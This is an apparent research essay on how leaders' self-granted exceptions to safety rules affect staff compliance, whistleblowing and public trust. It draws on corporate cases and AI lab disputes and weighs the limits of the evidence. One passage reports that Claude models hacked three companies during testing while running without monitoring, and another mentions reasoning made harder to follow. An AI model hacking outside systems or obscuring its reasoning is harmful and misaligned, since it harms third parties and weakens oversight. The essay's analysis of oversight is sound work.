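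JPMorgan acknowledged that it had delayed the SEC's access to evidence and in some instances prevented it permanently. Nobody knows how much harm the missing messages did, because they might have shown serious misconduct or nothing of interest. An executive's unlogged sessions on an unreleased model create the same problem.

### Six waivers before the Challenger accident

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven crew, because hot gas had leaked past the rubber rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. Since December 1982 NASA had classed these seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

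After a space shuttle flight in 1985, engineers found damage to the second of two rings in a booster's nozzle joint, which meant that the first had failed. That July Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, which barred further flights until NASA had dealt with the problem. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that Mulloy then "regularly waived" the constraint.

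Investigators at one of the Presidential Commission's hearings reviewed the paperwork. The technical reasons recorded for going ahead with the first flight were that a pressure check had confirmed the second ring was in place and that similar rings had survived damage in small-scale tests. NASA then lifted the constraint for five more flights. A handwritten note on the document read "constraint can be lifted by project manager".

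All six waivers were recorded in writing and apparently within the manager's authority, but the senior officials responsible for the launch decision didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stiffen the O-rings. Company executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. The leak began in a different joint from the one that had prompted the constraint, but the shuttle might well have stayed on the ground if NASA had enforced the constraint.

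The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected misconduct, which by her definition required breaking rules. She began by looking for violations in the Presidential Commission's report, she explains in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. After years in the archives, she concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, under which waivers were routine. She called what had gone wrong the "normalization of deviance". Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, managers saw the damage as more normal and accepted more of it the next time. The commission had also found that managers came to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable risk, but it put more emphasis on their failure to tell their superiors.

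If Vaughan is right, a safety rule can have no effect even when its waivers are recorded and authorised. Mulloy gained no personal privilege, and every waiver ended with the flight it covered. Yet the constraint stopped no flights, because the manager who had imposed it could keep waiving it and nobody above him was counting the waivers. An auditor who examined the waivers one at a time might have approved them all.

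The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they must have seemed. If each flight had a one-in-seven chance of disaster, six flights would still all return safely about 40% of the time. A lab that had skipped a safety test for six models without an accident would know just as little about whether the seventh was safe.

NASA's waivers don't seem to have made the engineers careless, since Thiokol's engineers were still objecting the night before Challenger's launch. The accident is a reason to judge an exception by more than its effect on staff. Even if everyone else at a lab keeps following the rules after its leaders waive a test, the untested model is no safer.

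### When a board applied the rule to its chief executive

In November 2019 McDonald's fired its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, for a relationship with an employee that broke company policy, according to the SEC (2023). But the board made an exception by dismissing him "without cause", which let him keep more than $40 million in share-based pay that he would otherwise have lost (A&O Shearman, *SEC Charged McDonald's For Public Disclosure Violations*, 2023). The SEC later charged McDonald's with failing to disclose that the board had used its discretion in this way.

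In 2020 McDonald's learned that Easterbrook had also concealed relationships with other employees from the board, and it sued him. In 2021 he returned cash and shares worth about $105 million. The SEC charged him in January 2023 with misleading investors about his dismissal. He agreed to pay $400,000 without admitting or denying the allegations (Schoenberg, 2023). *SEC Charges Ex-McDonald's CEO with Making False Statements About Termination* (Soglin, 2023) reports that he is also barred from serving as a company officer or director for five years.

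The McDonald's case shows that a board can remove a successful chief executive for breaking a rule that binds everyone. Nobody appears to have measured compliance there before and after, so the case isn't evidence that staff then follow the rules more carefully. The board's first decision also sent staff a mixed message, since Easterbrook lost his job but kept his shares. At OpenAI, the directors dismissed Altman, but he was reinstated within days.

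### Studies of executives who broke rules

Researchers have also compared large numbers of companies to see whether an executive's rule-breaking spreads. In *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) used background checks to find chief executives and finance chiefs with legal records, for offences ranging from traffic violations to drink-driving and domestic violence. Executives with records were more likely to commit accounting fraud.

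In their summary, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014) report no link between a chief executive's record of breaking rules and fraud by other insiders, honest accounting errors or other signs of weak controls. If these executives' attitude to rules had spread, their colleagues should have committed more fraud too. The lack of a link is evidence against the idea that a rule-breaking leader corrupts the whole company.

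Researchers found that chief executives who owned luxury cars, boats and houses were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but fraud by other insiders and honest errors were more common at their companies. The differences grew the longer the chief executive stayed. Such purchases break no rule, so staff can't have been copying a breach. The researchers found some evidence that the growing risk of fraud went with weaker board monitoring, more share-based pay and the appointment of a finance chief with similar tastes. At a lab, a leader's influence on pay, hiring and oversight may likewise matter more than the example she sets.

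The samples of fraud and error were small because background checks are expensive, and they included only misreporting that regulators had caught. Companies that were already lax may also have chosen particular kinds of executive. Dey later wrote for the American Association for Physician Leadership that 18% of chief executives in a search of more than 1,000 executives had been cited for infractions, some as minor as traffic offences. Few employees would know that their chief executive had a conviction for reckless driving, so such offences are a poor proxy for openly ignoring a company safety rule.

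Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, unethical culture, and corporate misbehavior*, studied something closer to self-exemption. They looked at chief executives who had benefited from backdated share options. Backdating means pretending that options were granted on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, which makes them more valuable. The firms these executives ran were more likely to commit fraud to overstate their earnings. The problem was concentrated in firms that had hired the chief executive from outside.

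An earlier version of the study, *Unethical Culture, Suspect CEOs and Corporate Misbehavior*, found that misconduct increased after such an outsider arrived, relative to other firms. This makes it more likely that the chief executive brought the problem to the company. But the study measured what firms did, so it can't distinguish employees who copied the chief executive from those who followed orders. Fastow's recruitment of his colleagues would have looked much like imitation in these data.

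### Why the cases look worse than the studies

The investigations at Enron and NASA can't show how often leaders' exceptions cause disasters, because investigators choose cases where something has gone wrong. When a board waives a rule for an executive and nothing happens, there is usually no inquiry, and often nobody outside the company hears of it. Suppose companies granted 1,000 such waivers and ten ended in scandal. Someone who read only the ten investigations would find a waiver in every one and might think waivers were ruinous, even though 99% had done no visible harm.

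Enron is an especially poor guide to how often this happens, because three expert witnesses told the Senate they couldn't recall a similar arrangement at any other public company. The bank cases are somewhat better, because regulators investigated many firms and examined the devices of a sample of staff. But in its announcements, the SEC covered only firms it had charged and did not say how many others it had checked and cleared.

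Hindsight makes the cases look worse as well. The investigators already knew that Enron had collapsed and Challenger had exploded when they asked which warnings people had missed. An executive reading the same papers beforehand would have seen those warnings among many others that came to nothing. Vaughan's work helps correct for this because she tried to reconstruct how the decisions looked to the managers at the time.

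The studies have the opposite weakness. Experimenters can't cause a corporate collapse, so they measure small thefts, missed handwashing or questionnaire answers. Their averages describe ordinary workplaces but are weak evidence about rare disasters. A leader's exception could have almost no effect on most staff and still lead a lab to release a catastrophically dangerous model. An estimate of how far compliance usually falls should therefore not be the basis for deciding whether an exception is acceptable when the rule protects against a disaster.

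The corporate cases and the studies agree most about financial incentives and about breaches that staff can see. Enron's bonuses seem to have worked as d'Adda's experiment would suggest, and breaches by senior people accompanied widespread breaches at both the banks and the Chicago hospital.

The cases match the studies less closely on resentment. Rees and colleagues found that hypocrisy made people more willing to steal, but the official accounts don't describe employees who broke rules to get back at a hypocritical boss. McMahon complained and moved to another post, and the Thiokol engineers argued for a delay. But investigators weren't looking for quiet acts of resentment and would probably have missed them.

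The cases and the studies differ most clearly over formal approval. Research on fair procedures suggests that staff will accept an exception more readily if someone other than the beneficiary approves it and records the reasons. That may be true, but Enron had its board's approval and NASA had written reasons, and neither prevented the harm. The research measures whether people still believe in a rule, and at Enron and NASA the formalities helped directors and managers keep believing in safeguards that no longer worked.

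## Whether staff will report a breach by senior leaders

Before the Enron and Challenger disasters, people inside the companies warned of trouble, but managers who wanted to go ahead didn't pass the warnings on. An AI lab's board will probably also depend on an employee to tell it that the chief executive has exempted herself from a safety rule. An employee is more likely to report a breach if she is sure she has seen one, expects someone to act on her report and doesn't expect to suffer for making it.

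### What a witness has to weigh

Suppose an engineer notices that the chief executive's sessions with an unreleased model don't appear in the logs. The board may have approved this in confidence, in which case her report would wrongly accuse the chief executive of misconduct. If the rule is vague, she will be even less sure that it was broken. She can report that a required test never took place, but if the framework requires only "adequate" safeguards, she can do little more than disagree with the chief executive about what is adequate.

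An employee may also doubt that a report would change anything. In August 2001 an Enron vice-president, Sherron Watkins, warned Kenneth Lay that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay passed the matter to Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, which had worked on some of the deals that worried her. The firm saw no need for a full independent investigation, and Enron was bankrupt within four months.

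*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October. According to the letter, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times, and the executives may remember it differently. If the account is right, employees with similar worries have less reason to raise them.

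Fear of punishment is often realistic. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. These frauds were big enough to become public, so the figure is probably too high for everyday complaints, but reporting a chief executive is more serious than an everyday complaint.

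Across three studies in *Encouraging Employees to Report Unethical Conduct Internally* (2013), David Mayer and colleagues found that ethical supervisors did most to encourage internal reporting when co-workers also behaved ethically. Fear of retaliation helped explain this pattern in two of the studies, but a belief that reporting was futile did not. So an engineer may still not report a breach to an honest manager if her teammates would shun her for it.

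The expectation that reporting will change nothing could matter more when the accused runs the company. Mayer and colleagues studied misconduct in general, where most employees who report a colleague can hope that someone higher up will deal with it. An engineer who reports the chief executive needs a board willing to act against the person it relies on for most of its information.

Researchers also have trouble measuring what people do rather than what they expect to do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. A lab's campaign to encourage speaking up may therefore improve staff survey answers much more than it improves reporting.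 The analysis also suggested that the workplace was a better predictor of retaliation than the reporter's personal characteristics, which is mildly encouraging because a lab can change its workplace.

### Silence, the hotline or the attorney general

A leader's bad example could make staff keep quiet or take their evidence elsewhere. Muel Kaptein's *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing* (2011) is the most useful study here because it measured both responses. In its survey, 5,065 working Americans rated the ethical culture of their organisation, including the example set by their own managers and by senior management. They also said how they would respond to wrongdoing: by doing nothing, confronting the wrongdoer, telling management, calling an ethics hotline or reporting it outside the organisation.

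Where several parts of the culture were stronger, people were more likely to say they would confront the wrongdoer, tell management or call the hotline, and less likely to say they would do nothing or report externally. A weaker culture therefore seems to reduce internal reporting and increase both silence and external reporting.

Fewer staff could report a breach overall even as outsiders, such as regulators, receive more reports. In a hypothetical well-run lab, of 100 people who witness a breach, 60 would report it internally, 5 would report it outside the lab and 35 would keep quiet. After the leaders exempt themselves, 30 might report internally, 15 might go outside and 55 might keep quiet. Outsiders would then receive three times as many reports, though 20 fewer people would report. Nobody knows the real figures for an AI lab.

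Kaptein's survey is only indirect evidence about leader hypocrisy, because it measured intentions and because ethical culture covers much more than whether leaders keep their own rules, including how clear the rules are and how openly staff can discuss them. But hypocritical leaders lose their staff's trust, and someone who distrusts the chief executive has an obvious reason not to use a hotline that the chief executive's staff run.

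For a director, then, a hotline that gets few reports may mean that nobody is breaking the rules or that nobody trusts the hotline. Few internal reports combined with leaks and public resignations would be a bad sign.

Researchers at frontier labs are also better placed to go public than most employees. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the most sought-after have had pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that their scarcity gives them enormous leverage over their employers. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. They were criticizing the company's general approach, which takes less inside evidence than accusing a particular executive of breaking a particular rule. The people with evidence of such a breach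 may include a junior tester or an executive's assistant, who can't count on another lab to hire them.

### Jes Staley and the Barclays letters

In June 2016 the British bank Barclays received two anonymous letters raising concerns about a senior executive it had recently hired. The letters also questioned chief executive Jes Staley's role in the hiring and how he had dealt with that person's problems at a previous employer.

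Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the letters. Colleagues told him this was inappropriate, and the team stopped. The following month he raised it again, mistakenly believing he was now free to go ahead. The team tried to trace the author of one letter and got help from an American law enforcement agency, but never identified the person.

Barclays' directors learned of this early in 2017, after an employee raised a concern. They hired a law firm to investigate, and it concluded that Staley had honestly but wrongly believed he was allowed to look for the author. The board reprimanded him in writing and later cut his bonus by £500,000, but it kept him on.

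In May 2018 Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Staley £642,430. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he lacked integrity. Because one of the letters complained about him, he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the bank's response. The regulators also required Barclays to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowing. New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million that December.

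Even a failed search can deter future whistleblowers, because it shows them that the chief executive will use the company's security staff to look for them. By ordering the search, Barclays' chief executive also exempted himself from the bank's procedures for protecting whistleblowers, in a case that concerned him.

Even so, the case is more encouraging than it looks, because colleagues told Staley no, an employee brought the matter up, and regulators could punish him personally. An AI lab could copy the first two protections, but it can't give regulators the power to punish its leaders, and California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Britain's rules on the conduct of individual senior managers.

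It is harder to judge whether the punishment was severe enough. Staley lost over £1.1 million in all, a large sum but much less than losing his job would have cost him. If Barclays would have dismissed a branch manager for trying to identify a whistleblower, keeping the chief executive was a second exemption. The public record contains no comparable case that would settle this.

### How likely is at least one report?

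A board may take comfort from the number of people who would know about a breach. If each of *n* witnesses reports with probability *p*, and each decides independently, the chance that nobody reports is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one report is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten witnesses each independently have a 20% chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report is about 89%. If fear halves each witness's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 65%.

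| Witnesses | Each reports with probability 0.2 | Each reports with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 27% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% |

If staff decide independently whether to report a breach, the table shows that even timid staff will almost certainly expose it when enough of them know about it. But people who work for the same boss usually don't decide independently, because they have seen the same colleague leave, heard the same rumours about why, and read the same message from management about loyalty.

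Suppose that half the time the staff are relaxed and each witness reports with probability 0.4, while the other half a recent dismissal has frightened them all and nobody reports. The average probability is still 0.2. With ten witnesses, someone will almost certainly report when the staff are relaxed, so the overall chance of a report is only about 50%. With twenty witnesses it is still about 50%, because the same dismissal frightens the extra ten.

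Fear rarely reduces the chance that someone will report to zero. If the two probabilities are 0.35 and 0.05, which also average 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten people reports is 69%, higher than 50% but still well below 89%.

Witnesses may also keep quiet because each assumes that somebody else has already reported. Some of those who know most about a leader's exception will have helped with it, so they would incriminate themselves by reporting it. One person's report may embolden others, but that doesn't make the first report more likely.

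A lab would therefore gain more from removing a shared cause of fear than from letting a few more people see the evidence. It also needs reports to reach someone who can act on them, because even an 89% chance of a report does very little good if every report goes to the person accused.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Former employees are often the best potential witnesses, because the company can no longer fire them. But until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

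Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the GPT-4 test in India, refused to sign the agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI relented after the press reported on the agreements, and he kept his shares.

Altman said at the time that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to former employees' shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI power over that equity. His signature shows that he approved them, though chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. Either way, the agreements protected OpenAI's leaders from some of the people who knew most about their conduct.

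In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI staff and two had worked at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. The signatories argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

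They asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not use contracts to stop people criticising their risks, or take away critics' shares. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets. And they would not retaliate against anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

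OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also reports that the company was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements and had created an anonymous hotline. The hotline partly met the second request. But a hotline that reports only to the company is least useful when the complaint is about the company's leaders, which is why the signatories wanted regulators and an independent body to receive reports too.

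### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, CNN (2026) reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

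Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, say she was dismissed within weeks of raising her objections. The timing is a reason to look into the case, but it doesn't show which account is true. The company might have fired her then to get rid of a critic, or because it had just finished investigating an unrelated complaint. Better evidence would be when the complaint against her was made, who investigated it, and whether the people who decided to fire her were the ones she had argued with.

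Nothing public suggests that adult mode broke a safety rule. Beiermeister opposed a decision that leaders were entitled to make, so she was dissenting, not reporting a breach. Her former colleagues might not draw that distinction. They know that a safety executive disagreed with the leadership and then lost her job, and they cannot check why. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, her dismissal can frighten them even if OpenAI's account is correct.

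### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a programme manager.

The trouble seems to have begun a month earlier, when The Information published an article describing a design that improved Astra's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. In September its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which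 summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Investigators found that the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". When they publicly challenged this, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but published no details.

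The researchers give a different account. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, report what each researcher says OpenAI told them.

| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the break-in | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to it was his job |
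| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | He was talking too much to outside safety organisations | He was arranging an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and had removed sensitive details from what he shared |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies that advise on or oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. They deny that they were The Information's source. They say they followed the working norms of the time, and that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". They also urge OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside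 the company.

OpenAI had reasons to be strict. The design of an unreleased model is very valuable to a rival, and disappearing messages make it impossible to check later what someone has shared. Weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging an OpenAI meeting room. A security team that ignored possible leaks from safety staff because they meant well would also be making an unjustified exception.

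The researchers also have a serious case. A company can't expect staff to work closely with outside investigators if it won't tell them which disclosures count as leaks. The reasons they say they were given differ, and Korbak says he got his only verbally. But both they and OpenAI have an obvious interest in their own versions of events. Someone who uses disappearing messages may be hiding a leak or protecting an innocent conversation from hackers, and, as with the bankers' missing texts, outsiders can't tell which once the messages are gone.

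The text of the information policy, the dates staff received it and the investigators' written findings could settle the dispute by showing whether the three researchers broke a clear rule or one that the company tightened afterwards. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and gave the company until 13 November to answer.

The lawmakers call the three "apparent whistleblowers", which goes further than the evidence. The three say they were doing their jobs, and none says that OpenAI fired them for reporting a leader who had broken a rule. But an employee who has seen such a breach may still conclude from the firings that reporting it is risky. Korbak et al. write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that's true, this shared fear could silence many witnesses at once.

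OpenAI had also fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had removed the confidential information first, and the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security and believed this contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denied. The similarity between the two cases may show that the company punishes critics, or that it enforces its secrecy rules consistently.

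### Did executives get away with similar conduct?

No public evidence shows that OpenAI treated an executive more gently than these researchers for similar conduct. Nobody has named an executive who kept their job after sharing sensitive information outside the approved procedures, hiding conversations with outsiders or opening someone else's email.

Koch, whose organisation supports AI whistleblowers, and two co-authors argue that OpenAI polices its safety staff but not its own behaviour. They point out that the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks. These delays are reasons to distrust OpenAI's disclosures, but they don't show unequal discipline, because a company's slowness to admit an accident isn't comparable to an employee's alleged leak. Murati's testimony about Altman concerns an attempt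 to avoid a safety review, which isn't comparable to a leak either.

We can infer little from this lack of evidence, since companies rarely publish disciplinary records. A director could find out by asking for a list of every suspected breach of the information policy over the past two years, with each person's rank, the evidence and the penalty. If engineers were fired for conduct that got executives only a private warning, the list would show it. The director should also ask whose phones the security team has inspected. If the team has checked only junior staff, it would have missed any breaches by executives.

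### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic has a separate policy for staff who think someone has broken its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It revised the policy in February 2026 and published the new text in March. Anthropic says this version adds reporting channels, matches version 3.0 of the scaling policy and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally helps an engineer who notices missing logs, for example, because she can find out whether a rule applies before she accuses anyone.

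AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, analysed what appears to be an earlier version of Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but research partners and outside evaluators could apparently use it too. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. AIWI stressed that the policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic deals with other misconduct under separate rules, which it had not published.

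The narrow scope has mattered more since version 3.0, in which Anthropic turned some of its requirements into recommendations. An employee can report a leader for skipping a required step, but the policy doesn't help much if the leader ignored a recommendation. So when a company loosens a safety commitment, it also reduces what its staff can report.

Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about the officer must reach a board member, but the scaling policy doesn't guarantee the same for complaints about the chief executive. This is a weakness because the officer may have to investigate a decision that he or she made with the chief executive.

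The officer may also be close to the leadership in other ways. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. A co-founder has the standing to confront the chief executive, which a junior compliance manager lacks. But Kaplan also has a founder's stake in the company's success and a long working relationship with the person he would be investigating.

The board has also depended heavily on the officer for information. The 2025 version of the scaling policy required the officer to report substantial breaches and general trends to the board regularly, but left the officer to judge which breaches were substantial. An officer could honestly decide that a single unlogged session by the chief executive was too minor to report.

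California's SB 53 is a useful backstop because it requires quarterly reports to directors. A complaint that Anthropic's chief executive broke the law should therefore reach the other directors within three months, whatever the officer thinks of it. The law also requires the company to send the person who made the complaint monthly updates on the investigation. But three months is too slow if the complaint concerns a dangerous model that the company plans to release next week.

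Anthropic could close most of the gap by sending every complaint about the chief executive, the officer or a founder directly to an independent director, who would choose an outside investigator. Until it does, an employee with evidence against a senior leader should find out who will read her report before she files it. She should also check that the reporting policy is up to date, because Anthropic has revised the scaling policy several times since February.

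### What the law protects, and whom it leaves out

Companies wrote all these policies and can change them. Employees need legal protection when a company is unwilling to follow its own rules.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act | Contractors, most other staff, and disclosures to journalists or outside researchers |
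| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff, shareholders and board members | Breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act | Dangers that break no EU law; uncertain help for staff based in the United States |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees, and contractors too in the version attached to the defence bill | A "substantial and specific" danger, or a breach of the law | Not in force |

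SB 53 protects covered employees who go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. That would help someone in Beiermeister's position, who can point to suspicious timing but has no access to the company's records, if she had made a report the law covers.

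*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people its whistleblower provisions protect. A software engineer who sees a vice-president skip a test may not be covered because safety isn't her job. She still has some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report a violation of any statute, because a large developer that breaks its published framework violates SB 53. A contractor hired to run the test has much weaker protection under either law.

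SB 53 sets a high bar for warnings about danger, because the danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this bar with good reason, but it matters less to someone who reports leaders for exempting themselves. She can report that the company broke the framework that the law enforces, without having to show that a catastrophe was likely.

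SB 53 would probably have protected the three dismissed OpenAI researchers if they had taken evidence of a breach to the attorney general, because they all worked on safety. But it doesn't protect conversations with METR or an outside researcher. An employee might sensibly ask an independent expert whether her worry is justified before she reports it, and she could lose her job for that conversation.

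The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide an internal reporting channel, and lets staff go straight to the authorities. Staff may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool. But a leader who breaks a voluntary promise hasn't necessarily broken EU law. An employee in San Francisco could submit evidence through the tool, though if she were fired for it, she might struggle to get a European court to reverse the dismissal.

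In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report an AI system they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company is breaking no law. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's proposal the strongest, though they think all three fail to address some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet.

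Grassley's federal bill would help most when leaders change the rules instead of breaking them. If a chief executive deleted a testing requirement just before a launch, an engineer might have no breach to report under SB 53, but under the federal bill she could still warn the government that the untested model was dangerous.

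## Whether outsiders will still believe the commitments

An employee who doubts a safety commitment can look at the logs or ask the colleague who ran the tests. Customers, governments and rival labs usually have only the company's word, and they may learn of a leader's exception months later or never. The damage an exception does to their trust depends partly on how much they could learn from a lab's promise in the first place.

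### What a promise tells people who can't check it

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, warned reporters in September 2026 that outsiders can't fully rely on labs' own accounts of how safe their models are. He was concerned that labs run models internally with safeguards switched off, so the tests they publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic, for example, said in July that its Claude models hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Chan had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so he is hardly hostile to the labs.

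Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something that other people can't observe directly. A promise works as a signal only if making it is riskier for a company that doesn't mean to keep it. Suppose half of all labs would keep a promise to test every model and half would drop it under pressure. If breaking the promise has no consequences, every lab makes it, and the chance that any given lab will keep it is still only 50%. If fear of exposure stops four in five of the unreliable labs from making the promise, the chance that a lab that makes it will keep it rises to about 83%.

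An unreliable lab gains from making the promise whenever

*B* > *p* × *C*

where *B* is the value of the goodwill it wins, *p* is the chance that outsiders discover the breach and *C* is what discovery would cost. If the goodwill is worth $50 million and the chance of discovery is one in five, discovery has to cost more than $250 million to deter the lab. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so in the United States nearly all the deterrence has to come from lost business and reputation.

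Leaders who can secretly make exceptions reduce *p*. They also harm honest labs, because outsiders who can't tell which labs are honest will discount every lab's promises. An honest lab can respond by making its breaches easier to see or by doing something expensive. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September and Anthropic held back its latest model in November, they gave up sales whether or not anyone believed their reasons. Outsiders could learn more from those delays than from another version of a framework, although a lab might also delay a model because it isn't ready to sell.

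### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argue that people condemn hypocrites because their criticism of others falsely signals their own virtue. In one experiment, 619 people read about possible wrongdoing, such as a runner taking banned drugs or a student cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the conduct, but only when they knew nothing about how that character behaved, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than directly denying having done it. Participants thought worse of a character who downloaded music illegally and condemned the practice than of one who downloaded it illegally and lied about it.

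A chief executive who attacks careless rivals may win more trust than one who only says her own lab is careful. The critic also has more to lose if it turns out she skipped a test.

Jordan and colleagues also tested "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it. Confessing to an unrelated lapse of equal seriousness did not help.

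By analogy, a lab that discloses an exception avoids the extra penalty for deceiving people, though outsiders may still penalise it for the skipped test. Hiding the exception avoids both penalties at first but risks both later. The disclosure also has to cover the rule the lab broke, so having admitted to a few late tests would not excuse secretly waiving a security standard. The honest hypocrites in the experiments volunteered their lapses, so the results are weaker evidence about an executive who confesses after a reporter calls.

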